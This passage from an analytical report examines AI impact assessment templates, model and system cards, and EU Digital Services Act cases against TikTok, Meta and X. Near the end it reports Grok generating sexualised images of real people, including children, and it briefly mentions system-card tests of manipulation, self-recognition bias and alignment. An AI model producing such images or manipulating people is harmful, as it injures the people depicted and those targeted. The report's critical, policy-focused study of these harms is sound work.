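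The heading for systemic effects came out of the third version. One researcher wanted to see more about the system's "broader impact on society". A compliance expert had tried to explain to her company's teams that they needed to identify risks to organisations, individuals and groups, but they found this "too complicated and too remote" from how they thought about the business.

Bogucka and colleagues responded by sorting the template's risks by where they come from, rather than by who suffers, as the regulations do. They used Weidinger and colleagues' three layers of capability, human interaction and systemic impact, and put mitigations and benefits under the same headings. The practitioners found this easier to work with. Because the three layers are fairly close to first-, second- and third-order effects, this suggests that engineers can work with such a scheme if it is presented well.

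The evidence that the template works is thin, though. Two practitioners who had worked on an app that monitors employees' behaviour in meetings supplied answers for a sample report. Eight other practitioners and five compliance experts then compared it with a more conventional report on the same app. In the published version of the study by Bogucka and colleagues, the new template's average ratings on the four design goals were between 3.87 and 4.12 out of 5. But the two reports had almost the same content. The new one changed the arrangement of the risks and the format of the intended use, and added a section on benefits. The ratings show that readers liked the new template, but not whether its headings would help anyone think of more harms.

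The sample report did name at least one effect on society, a possible loss of public trust in workplace technology. Its proposed mitigations included anonymised data, more representative training data and regular audits. These might make the app fairer, but they would not obviously reassure employees who object to the monitoring itself.

The template is also lopsided in the same way as Canada's. Its benefits section calls for "direct and indirect advantages" and emphasises long-term positive effects, but the instructions for its risk section don't mention indirect or long-term harms.

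| | Canada's questionnaire | Article 27 | Template by Bogucka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who are not users | Mainly "clients"; also staff, and communities in the consultation questions | Yes, any people or groups "likely to be affected" | Yes, anyone the system affects, and society |
| Responses to the system | Only fraud and staff's over-reliance | Not mentioned | Human interaction risks and foreseeable misuse |
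| Combined effects with other systems | No | No | Only interaction with other systems, as a form of misuse |
| Long-term effects | Yes, how long a decision's effects last | No, only how long the system will be in use | Mentioned for benefits |
| Reassessment | On a schedule, and when functions or scope change | When the deployer considers an item out of date | Recommended when the life-cycle stage or social context changes |
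| Who answers | Federal departments, ideally a mixed team | Public bodies, providers of public services, some credit and insurance firms | Voluntary: developers, managers and compliance staff |

None of the three templates has a direct question about effects that many organisations produce together. Based on the theoretical arguments, these seem to be the easiest effects for a single assessor to miss.

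One compliance expert in the study gave an example of why the template should treat a change in social context as a reason to reassess. A national system that estimated different groups' chances in the labour market became unusable during the COVID-19 pandemic, and its documented limitations had not included such risks. This could happen without any change to the software. Canada's schedule would eventually prompt a review in such a case, but Article 27 would do so only if the deployer decided that one of the six items was out of date.

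### The hiring screener on two forms

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has used Canada's questionnaire to assess hiring software. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* says were released on 28 February 2024, cover a pilot in which the Secretariat planned to use software from a company called Knockri to screen about 350 candidates for administrative and executive jobs. The case is especially informative because the Secretariat also maintains the questionnaire, although its human resources staff completed this one, using an earlier version of the form.

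Candidates record spoken answers to interview questions. The software transcribes the answers, picks out the work-related behaviours they describe, and compares these with a list for each question. The score is the percentage of listed behaviours that the candidate mentioned. The Secretariat said that a human resources adviser would review every candidate whatever the score, and that candidates could choose an in-person assessment instead.

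The project got a raw score of 33, which the mitigation answers reduced to 28, placing it at Level 1. Of the 33 points, 16 came from questions about data, such as who had collected it. Only five came from the ratings of effects on rights, equality, health, economic interests and the environment, because the respondents rated each effect as "little to no impact". At Level 1 the rules required no peer review, no notice to candidates and no direct human involvement in decisions, so the Secretariat's human review was voluntary.

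A low level may be defensible for a small pilot with a human check on every case, but some of the reasoning is less defensible. On economic interests, the respondents argued that labour market conditions matter more than selection procedures and that "the number of job openings remains static". That is Hedden and Raghavan's point about total employment, but the question on the form was about the economic interests of individuals. A candidate whom the software wrongly marks down may lose a job to someone else, which harms her even if the number of openings stays the same.

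Another answer appears to be wrong. The respondents said the system would not use personal information as input, which added no points. Yet they described the input as recordings of candidates' answers, and elsewhere on the form they called those recordings personal information. This was a factual question about a first-order matter, and the respondents knew the system well. If they could get it wrong, asking how applicants will behave in two years does not guarantee a good answer. A template's wording can reveal a scope failure, but it is weak evidence about the other three kinds of failure.

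The respondents did think about indirect effects when those effects were beneficial. Under public benefits, they wrote that the software would enhance "public trust in the organization's hiring practices", which is a third-order effect. They also argued that without automation the department would probably run fewer external recruitment drives, which could harm its efforts to increase diversity. Both claims answered questions about the system's benefits or the drawbacks of not using it.

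The respondents did not discuss how candidates might adapt, although their description suggests a way. If the score depends on mentioning behaviours from a list, candidates who learn the list can mention more of them. The Secretariat planned to email candidates beforehand to explain how the platform works, and the software produces feedback reports that employers can share. Goergen and colleagues have since found that people present themselves differently when they believe an AI will assess them. This does not prove that candidates would have gamed the pilot, but a question about adaptation might have led the respondents to consider the possibility.

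The 2025 wording would have elicited a little more, and the template by Bogucka and colleagues probably more again.

| Effect of a hiring screener | Canada's questionnaire, 2025 wording | Template by Bogucka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| It rejects good candidates | Direct question about people "wrongfully included or overlooked" | Capability risks |
| Candidates learn what it rewards | Only if the department regards them as malicious | Human interaction risks |
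| Employers stop trusting applications | No question | Systemic impact risks |
| Many employers reject the same people | No question | Possibly systemic impact risks |

The right-hand column shows where an assessor could record each effect, but she might not record it. "Human interaction" covers people's experience of the system, so she might write that candidates find recorded interviews stressful but not mention coaching. Under "systemic impact" she might reason, correctly, that 350 interviews won't change how the labour market works. That heading refers to the effects of one system's use, so it doesn't solve the problem of effects to which many systems each contribute a small share.

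### How broad a template should be

There are good reasons to keep a template narrow. The people who complete it can answer questions about their own data and procedures, but many would have to guess at an AI system's effects on society. Narrow answers are also easier to enforce. A regulator can ask for proof that a department tested its system on people with disabilities, and the Canadian guide tells departments to have documentary evidence ready. Showing that a department was wrong to call the risk to public trust "low" would be much harder, especially before launch.

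Narrow forms are also quicker to complete. The Secretariat's human resources staff used a version of the Canadian questionnaire that had about 80 questions and took "at least 35 minutes", according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. By comparison, DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a Catalan form that combines a data protection assessment with a fundamental rights assessment, is 64 pages long. A small public body could spend weeks on such a form for a system that affects few people, and staff under that pressure may well copy answers from the last one.

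Broad headings can also be vague. One compliance expert told Bogucka and colleagues that "systemic risk" has different meanings in different EU laws, including the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms. Another said the biggest challenge was making sure teams had the skills and knowledge to complete an assessment. Bogucka and colleagues add that people may be afraid to report negative impacts. An open heading makes it easy to leave such impacts out, because a blank space looks much like a finding of no risk.

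The main argument for a broad template is that people tend to think about what a form mentions. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) provides some evidence for this from a classroom exercise. Students who completed different templates, including Microsoft's and Canada's, came away with concerns that their own template had named. The Knockri assessment fits the same pattern, since the form included a question about public benefits and the answer listed several. If the wording has this much influence, leaving out indirect harms makes the finished document look more favourable than the assessor's own view might have been.

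A question can be narrow in form and still concern an indirect effect, so the choice may be less stark than it seems. Canada's yes-or-no question about staff numbers, for example, covers something the organisation might do in response to the system. A form for hiring software could ask what candidates will be able to learn about the scoring, whether the employer will check for coached answers after six months, and how many other employers use the same product for similar jobs. These questions are specific enough for a regulator to verify the answers, and would probably add minutes rather than weeks to the assessment.

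Many employers would have to answer "unknown" to the last question, at least until their vendor told them. On a form scored as Canada's currently is, that answer would count as the lowest risk. A better form would assign points to "unknown" or require the department to find out by a set date.

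## What completed model cards and system cards report

The Knockri form is a single completed assessment and may not be typical. Developers have published hundreds of thousands of model cards, so researchers can count the risks listed in them and compare the totals with other lists. These counts are good evidence of what developers tell the public but much weaker evidence of what they consider in private.

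### Nearly half a million model cards

Hugging Face is a website where companies, researchers and hobbyists share AI models for others to download. Developers can attach a card to each model, and the site's default template asks about the model's risks. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected the site's cards in July 2024 and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and related topics.

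| | Number | Share of all cards |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards | 461,181 | 100% |
| Cards with a section on risks | 64,116 | 14% |
| Cards that name at least one risk | 9,668 | 2.1% |
| Different risk sections, after removing copies | 2,672 | 0.6% |

Of the 64,116 risk sections, 96% were exact duplicates, mostly because developers had left the template's request for risk details unanswered (52,983 cases). Some other cards only referred to another model's card. About one card in fifty named any risk.

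Better templates alone may do little to improve reporting on risks. The template included a heading for risks, but Hugging Face sets no standard for what a card must contain, and most developers who kept the heading wrote nothing under it.

Copying a risk section can be reasonable. Many models are fine-tuned, meaning that an existing model has been trained further for a particular purpose, and they may well inherit the original's biases. Rao and colleagues suspect that this explains why the share of cards with a risk section fell from 17% in October 2022 to 14% in July 2024. But a copied section covers only the risks the original developer considered. If someone turns a general language model into a CV screener and keeps the old card, the card will mention job applicants only if the original developer thought of them.

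The count gives a student's experiment the same weight as a model that thousands of companies use. The 2% figure may therefore understate how often people who rely on a model can read something about its risks.

### Which risks developers name

Rao and colleagues sorted the risks using GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which first reduced each section to short statements, for example that a model performs worse in languages other than English. It then put each statement into one of seven categories from the MIT Risk Repository, a collection of 967 risks drawn from 43 academic and industry frameworks. Because GPT-4o's answers varied, the researchers had it classify each statement three times and kept a category only if it came up at least twice.

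GPT-4o's labels matched human judgement on 84% of a sample of 50 risks, and on 83% of the risks that the repository's staff had labelled by hand. The model's most common mistake was to put too many risks under misuse, misinformation or technical failure, categories that overlap. The researchers then reviewed the catalogue by hand and judged fewer than 1% of the risks to be in the wrong category.

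They sorted real harms from the AI Incident Database in the same way. The database held 869 incidents in January 2025. Contributors submit news reports to it, and volunteer editors review them.

| | Risks on developers' cards | Risks on researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content and technical failure | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
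| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The top row combines two of the seven categories, and its figure for researchers is what remains after subtracting the other rows. Because all the figures are shares of a total, a developer who adds five warnings about bias lowers the share of everything else without omitting anything.

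Developers mostly name faults in the model itself, such as stereotypes in its output or poor results on long texts. Some cards mention bias in hiring, which is a first-order effect of an AI screener. Job quality, the concentration of power and environmental damage each made up only 0.1% to 0.3% of the risks that developers named.

Socioeconomic and environmental harms make up only 4% of recorded incidents, but this is weak evidence that the developers are right and that researchers, at 18%, worry too much. Slow harms are much less likely to get into the database, because an incident has to be reported in the news before anyone can submit it. News reports are usually about events, such as a person losing their savings to a deepfake. Employers' falling trust in cover letters, which Cui and colleagues measured on Freelancer.com, had no date and no obvious victim. Rao and colleagues likewise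 note that systemic harms in general take longer to appear and are harder to trace.

The true share is therefore probably higher than 4%, though nobody knows by how much. The researchers' 18% is not necessarily right either. The repository records how often a risk appears in published frameworks, and researchers presumably borrow from one another when writing them, so a risk can appear often without being likely.

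Malicious use is a better test of whether developers overlook indirect effects, because fraud tends to be discovered sooner. It is also close to a second-order effect, since the harm depends on how someone chooses to use the model. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of recorded incidents, but malicious use of every kind makes up only 4% of the risks on developers' cards. Slow reporting cannot explain that gap, and GPT-4o's errors probably don't either, since it tended to put too many risks under misuse.

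Part of the gap may come from comparing different kinds of systems. Most models on Hugging Face are language models, while the systems involved in the incidents range from warehouse robots to image search. The maker of a model that sorts film reviews has little reason to warn about scams. Developers may also be catching up. The share of malicious uses among the risks they named quadrupled between 2022 and 2024. Rao and colleagues link this increase to the growing number of models that handle images and other media.

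Some cards hint at an indirect harm but are too vague to be useful. One developer of a text-to-video model listed the risk "outputs realistic faces". Realistic faces are the first step toward a deepfake scam, but a reader can't tell whether the developer had thought of the scam. If not, this is an identification failure. Other developers wrote only that their model "makes mistakes". The catalogue counts such an entry as one risk, the same as a precise warning.

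### What large developers publish at release

Hugging Face includes many small projects. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, focused on better-known developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They examined 186 reports that developers published when they released general-purpose models, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders.

The researchers scored each report on seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A report scored 0 on a topic if it contained no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention such as "we check for bias", 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. The scores measure how much a report discloses, so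 a report could still score 3 for a thorough account of a poor test.

Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' averaged 2.64. The 0.77 presumably includes material that developers published after release. It cannot be the average for release reports alone, because universities had the highest average of any sector, at 0.77, and companies averaged only 0.56. The quarterly averages that Reuel and colleagues give for the 186 release reports imply an overall mean of about 0.56.

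The comparison with outsiders is also uneven, because Reuel and colleagues found the outside sources largely by searching for evaluations of the seven topics, whereas a release report scored zero on every topic it left out. The 2.64 is therefore evidence that outsiders go into detail on the topics they choose to study, but not that they cover most topics for most models.

The omissions from release reports are clearer evidence. Developers covered sensitive content most often, but half the reports omitted it. 83% omitted privacy, and 92% omitted the labour of data workers and moderators. Outsiders published no evaluations of that labour, probably because they would need information that only the developers have.

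Weighting the quarterly averages by the number of reports gives these yearly scores:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release reports | 17 | 38 | 74 | 47 |
| All seven topics | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Bias | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The mix of developers changed over these years, which could lower the averages by itself, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta published strong evaluations of bias with its OPT model and its first two Llama models, but mentioned bias only vaguely with its most recent release. The overall average recovered somewhat at the end of the period, rising from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 in the third, although the later figure covers only 11 models and environmental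 reporting did not recover.

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and non-profit organisations that develop models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that bias was not a priority and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another called the environment "a touchy subject" that companies leave out because they don't want to look bad. Toxic output gets more attention because it can embarrass a company's customers. Other interviewees gave more innocent reasons, such as a lack of staff or good methods.

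Ten interviews cannot represent the industry, but they are consistent with the decline in environmental reporting. Developers had published environmental figures a few years earlier, so they knew about the issue and had at least some way to measure it. The decline therefore looks more like a choice about what to publish than a failure to identify the issue. This is close to what Selbst expected of firms that interpret social harm in terms of their own priorities.

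The study provides little evidence about second- and third-order effects, because Reuel and colleagues deliberately excluded effects on society. They scored only what a developer can evaluate without knowing how people will use the model. This ruled out changes in trust, inequality and the concentration of authority, which depend on deployment. The seven topics they scored are the easier part of a social impact assessment, since a developer can, for example, measure the electricity used in training without predicting anybody's behaviour. Companies that leave out effects they can measure seem unlikely to do better on those they would have to forecast, but the study did not test this.

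### Two system cards from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. It covers catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, harmful requests, the safety of agents, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), the model's welfare and its capabilities. No heading in the table of contents refers to energy use, effects on jobs or the combined effects of many deployments. Lack of space is unlikely to be the reason, because the chapter on the model's welfare takes up 27 pages and the one on capabilities 40.

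The card has a short section on the crowd workers who help improve and test the models. Anthropic writes that it uses only platforms that share its belief in fair pay and commit to safe workplaces. The section would probably score 1 on Reuel and colleagues' scale because it gives no pay rates or working hours.

Some of the test results are relevant to employment more broadly. The card has a section on "real-world professional tasks", including legal and office work. According to the executive summary, the model matches or exceeds its predecessor on agentic coding benchmarks at roughly half the cost per task. An economist estimating the effect on programmers' jobs would want figures like these. Anthropic presents them as evidence of the model's capabilities and does not discuss in the summary what cheaper coding might mean for programmers.

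Anthropic does assess some indirect effects. For example, it tests whether the model can run influence campaigns, which cause harm by changing what people believe. A version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. But the company called the result inconclusive, because the test used simulated people as targets and seemed so easy that it could not distinguish between strong models. Anthropic had identified an indirect effect but could not estimate its size before release.

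It also assesses how much the model speeds up Anthropic's own AI research. This is an indirect effect too, because the danger comes from what the company could build with the extra speed. Anthropic judged that the acceleration was in line with existing trends.

Both effects fall under Anthropic's policies on severe risks, which suggests that a developer can assess indirect effects when its own rules require it. The company describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a framework for the most serious, catastrophic risks. Employers' loss of trust in job applications is not a catastrophe in that sense, so an assessment under that policy would have no reason to consider it, which would be a deliberate scope failure.

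One heading in the alignment chapter refers to "self-recognition bias", which appears to be related to the preference that Xu and colleagues found when a model screened CVs it had written. A test of that preference would cover the first link in the hiring screener's chain of effects, but it would not show how many applicants will start using the same model as the employer, or what employers will do once they notice.

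Anthropic seems to have kept much the same structure in the card for its next model, Claude Fable 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the November card and gives section numbers that match those of the September card for catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, harmful requests and agents.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) directly addresses emotional dependence. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. With users who are, or seem to be, under 18, it must also avoid romantic roleplay and must not present itself as a substitute for real relationships. ChatGPT encourages teenagers to take a break after long sessions. OpenAI tested the model against its standards for teenagers, using difficult examples based on real use, and found that Astra did better than the previous model on emotional reliance.

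These tests measure what the model writes, not whether teenagers come to depend on it. Dependence could develop even if every reply followed the rules, because the model is patient and always available. To measure that, OpenAI would have to follow users over time. OpenAI also warns that the results are not estimates of how often problems occur in ordinary use.

Developers can update a system card after release. OpenAI's change log has six entries for September 2026. The company corrected its scores on a medical benchmark, clarified how it had tested alignment, and added an appendix on Dots, the always-on agents it runs on Astra. None of the entries describes an effect OpenAI had observed among users, but the same format could include one.

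### Whether the maker of a base model can know its uses

Developers can reply that much of this criticism is aimed at the wrong people, because a base model can end up in a hiring screener, a children's toy or a tax office, and its maker cannot study each of these in advance. Reuel and colleagues accept a version of this argument. They excluded deployed systems from their study partly because assessing one requires knowledge of its setting that the makers of base models often lack.

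The reply is convincing in the case of many developers on Hugging Face, who usually cannot see what people do with a model after downloading it. An employer that uses the model to build a tool for screening job applicants knows far more about the applicants and the jobs, and seems the right organisation to assess the tool's effects on those applicants.

The argument that developers can't predict how their models will be used is less convincing for companies that run their models as a service. OpenAI bases some of its safety tests on examples from real conversations, so it knows something about how people used its earlier models. Anthropic's usage policy sets special requirements for high-risk uses, so it must have some idea of what those uses are. Neither company can predict every application, but both could describe common ones and say how people might respond to them.

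Some indirect effects do not depend on the details of a particular use. The developer of a base model could warn that people judged by the model are likely to learn what it rewards and change their behaviour, whether they are applicants, students or borrowers. Rao and colleagues recommend that every statement of risk at least describe the situation in which the harm might occur. They also suggest that developers use lists of known risks as prompts, or software that proposes risks for a given model.

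Combined effects are the hardest to assign to anyone. An employer does not know how many other employers use screeners built on the same model. The model's developer may know how many customers it has, but not which of them are rejecting the same applicants. Each could truthfully say the other is better placed to assess the problem, so the effect might appear in neither the developer's system card nor the employer's impact assessment.

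### What developers keep private

Developers may know much more than they publish. Anthropic's system card links to a redacted version of the company's August 2026 risk report. The card also refers to a separate framework for complying with Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign the code agree to give the EU's AI Office a model report on serious risks, but they do not have to publish it in full. A harm missing from a public card could therefore appear in a report that only the regulator has read.

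A published card can also make a developer seem more attentive to risks than it was. A risk section copied from another card shows that somebody once thought of the risk, but not that the developer who copied it did. And a developer can name a risk without having changed anything because of it.

Counts of published cards are especially weak evidence about response failures. Developers normally publish a card when they release a model, so if a company cancelled a release because it feared the indirect effects, there would probably be no card. A sample of cards therefore tends to leave out the reviews that worked best. The cards can also leave out warnings that a company overrode. In 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts.

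## What regulators found in platforms' systemic-risk assessments

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks they pose to society. The European Commission enforces this requirement and can fine platforms for a poor assessment. It can also obtain their internal documents, so it can see private company discussions that readers of a system card can't. By early December 2026, it had challenged the assessments of TikTok and Meta and was investigating X's.

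### What the law requires

The strictest rules in the DSA apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of its population. Article 34 requires them to assess their "systemic risks" every year. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, list the four kinds of risk they must cover:

- the spread of illegal content
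- effects on fundamental rights
- effects on elections, public debate and public security
- harms related to gender-based violence, public health and people's well-being.

For the last three, the law refers to "actual or foreseeable" negative effects. The platform must also consider how its own systems contribute, including its advertising, content moderation and recommender system, the algorithm that chooses what each user sees. A recommender system affects well-being or elections mostly by changing what people watch and do, so the duty covers many second-order effects and some third-order effects, such as a lasting change in public debate.

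Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks that the platform identifies. Under Article 37, an outside firm audits the platform's compliance each year, and Article 42 requires the platform to publish a report of its assessment. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. According to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025. With sales of $186 billion, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion.

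These articles roughly match the four failures. A platform may breach Article 34 if it leaves out a relevant system, overlooks an effect or misjudges its size, and Article 35 if it assesses a risk properly but does too little about it. The AI Act's assessments have not yet begun, so the DSA is the closest thing so far to a legal test of assessments aimed at indirect effects.

The DSA is an imperfect test of foresight, however. The legal question is whether the platform was diligent, and a diligent assessor can still make a bad forecast. Most of the reports also concern services that people have used for years, so platforms can measure how users behave instead of predicting it. But a platform must assess a new feature before launch if the feature would have a critical impact on its risks. That duty matters most for X's chatbot, Grok.

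### What outside readers found in the first reports

Sekwenz and colleagues compared 19 reports from the first round, in 2023. They focused on sampling, or how a platform or its auditor selects the content or decisions to check. Snapchat took random samples every day to estimate how much content broke its rules or the law, and reported a margin of error of ±5 percentage points. YouTube had people review samples of videos to estimate how many violations its automated systems had missed, but didn't give the sample size. Meta mentioned "continuous testing" without explaining it. In their table of risk assessments, the researchers marked the sampling method as "not clear" for ten of the 15 platforms or groups of platforms.

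This test is narrow, but it bears directly on estimation, because outsiders can't judge a platform's estimate of a risk unless the platform explains how it measured that risk. Even the best method in the comparison, Snapchat's sampling, has limited value for indirect effects. It measures how much content breaks the rules, so it would not detect harm from allowed content or from the hours people spend watching it.

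The researchers also thought that Snapchat had gaps in its handling of emerging risks, that LinkedIn lacked detailed long-term plans and that Pinterest paid little attention to systemic risks. Each criticism is only a few words long, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it.

The audits do not fill the gap. When there were more than 250 items to check, the accountancy firm EY typically tested 25, and at least 15 more if it found a problem. If 5% of a platform's decisions were wrong, a random sample of 25 would contain no errors about 28% of the time (0.95²⁵). A sample of that size can help an auditor confirm that a company follows its own procedures, but it is much less useful for checking whether the company has considered the right risks.

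### How the Commission's cases arise

A preliminary finding is the Commission's provisional view that a company has broken the law. The company can then examine the Commission's file and reply in writing before the Commission makes a final decision. All three findings described below, two against TikTok and one against Meta, are preliminary. The Commission has fined X €120 million under the DSA, but for misleading "verified account" signals and for shortcomings in its advertising records and researchers' access to data, not for its risk assessments.

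A case can end without a fine. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA* notes that the Commission closed the advertising part of its TikTok investigation in December 2025, after the company made binding commitments.

The Commission also investigates platforms that it already has reason to suspect. In Meta's case, regulators in Ireland, Czechia and Austria had passed on complaints. The European consumer organisation BEUC had also sent evidence and asked the Commission to speed up, according to its *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns*. The cases can therefore show how assessments fail but not how often, because a platform with an excellent assessment would probably never appear in a press release. The lack of a case also doesn't mean that an assessment was good. Commission officials acknowledged in November that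 other platforms had problems similar to TikTok's.

### TikTok and compulsive use

The first finding, on 6 February 2026, concerned TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the company did not adequately assess how these features could harm users' physical and mental well-being, and disregarded signs of compulsive use such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

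TikTok could measure this second-order effect because it knows when its users are online. At the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026), a spokesman said that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok, and that it is by far the most used platform after midnight among those aged 13 to 18. These figures show that heavy use is fairly common, but not that TikTok's design causes it. The Commission relies on scientific research for its cautious claim that the design "may lead to compulsive behaviour".

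The Commission also thought TikTok's safeguards were weak because users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parental controls require time and skill from parents. The Commission wants TikTok to change its basic design, for instance by phasing out infinite scroll and adding effective breaks, including at night.

TikTok told Stokel-Walker that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" and that it would challenge them by every means available. There is also a scientific dispute over the term "addictive". Carolina Are, a social media researcher at the London School of Economics, told Stokel-Walker that courts and policymakers were testing whether it is the correct term.

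If the Commission is right, this looks like an estimation failure. TikTok acknowledged in its 2025 report that its recommender system may contribute to extended use, and listed extended use as a possible source of harm. But according to the Commission, TikTok ignored the data that would have shown how large the effect was.

### TikTok and repeated recommendations

The second finding followed on 6 November. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which a user watches a video about sadness or body image, the algorithm recommends more of the same, and the user keeps watching. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that investigators deliberately studied videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules. Officials said such videos could seem harmless individually but cause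 damage through repetition, especially to young and vulnerable people. Checking videos one at a time would not reveal that harm. The algorithm was working as its designers intended, showing people more of what held their attention.

TikTok had also identified this effect. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) found a section on "Concentrated Content" in the company's 2025 report. In that section, TikTok acknowledged that its recommendations can narrow what people see, and that repeatedly watching similar videos may harm well-being even when every video complies with its rules.

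The weakness was in the ratings. TikTok put Concentrated Content into a broad category called "Online Engagement Risks", along with social comparison, dangerous challenges, extended use and other problems. It then rated the whole category once:

| | TikTok's rating for all "Online Engagement Risks" |
|---|---|
| Severity | Medium-High |
| Probability | Likely |
| Risk before safeguards | Medium-High |
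| Risk after safeguards | Medium |

A reader cannot tell from this whether TikTok considered repeated exposure better or worse than the other items, or how a 13-year-old's risk compares with an adult's. Isola adds that TikTok gave little information about what users see after a first video, such as how often similar ones follow and whether they become more extreme.

The fall from Medium-High to Medium is also hard to justify on the published evidence. TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", where the algorithm avoids showing too many similar videos in a row. But to support the lower rating, TikTok cited the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows, so this number can't show whether dispersion works, as Isola points out. She also found that TikTok measured how many people used its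 user-controlled tools but not whether the tools helped.

The Commission did its own tests. Officials told journalists that they had analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. They keep the details of their methods secret to stop platforms from gaming the tests, so outsiders can't check the Commission's estimate either.

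TikTok replied that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that distorted how the platform works. The company said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see (AsiaOne, *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects*, 2026).

This too is best described as an estimation failure, if the Commission's view stands. TikTok foresaw the effect and introduced dispersion as a safeguard, but seems to have had poor evidence that it worked. If TikTok knew it didn't work and carried on anyway, that would be a response failure. The Commission has internal documents that might settle this, but it doesn't say in its public statement what TikTok's staff believed.

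TikTok once had a way to test whether one of its safeguards worked. Martin describes a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review of the death of a 16-year-old American, who took his own life in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. He had been in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom the company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. This does not show that the changes would have saved him, but comparing that group with other users could have produced much better evidence about the safeguard than the number of banned videos TikTok removed.

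### Meta and scam advertisements

On 3 December the Commission addressed fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Some use AI-generated images of public figures who appear to have profited from an investment. People who click on the advertisements typically reach a fake website that asks for their payment details. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), people in the EU saw millions of such advertisements billions of times.

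The harm is second-order because it depends on criminals exploiting Meta's advertising system. The Commission says that Meta identified the risk, and that it "remained largely unchanged" over the company's first four annual reports for the two platforms, but that Meta failed to learn from experience. According to the Commission, Meta did not properly assess the risk's probability and severity or the tactics that scammers repeatedly used. The Commission also says that Meta lacked adequate measures to detect fake accounts that posted scam advertisements in bulk, and adequate tools for users to report them.

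Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), relaying the Associated Press, reports that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it fights scams and the criminals behind them.

The risk could have stayed the same even if Meta did more each year to reduce it, because scammers adapt and generative AI has made it easier to impersonate people. But some of the steps the Commission wants are basic, such as verifying who advertisers are and letting users easily report large numbers of suspected scams. If such measures were still missing or inadequate after four rounds of assessment, the assessments had too little influence on what the company did.

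This is the clearest response failure among the Commission's cases, although it includes an alleged estimation failure. The classification depends partly on how serious Meta judged the risk to be, and the press release doesn't give Meta's ratings. If Meta repeatedly rated the risk as low, the failure was mainly one of estimation. Meta also had a commercial reason not to remove too many advertisements, because it earns money from them, but the Commission doesn't allege that this was the motive.

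### X and Grok

Grok is an AI chatbot built into X, the social media platform. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could upload a photo of a real person and ask Grok to alter it. Some used Grok to undress people in photos, including children, or put them in sexual positions. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, as saying that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse that then spread on X.

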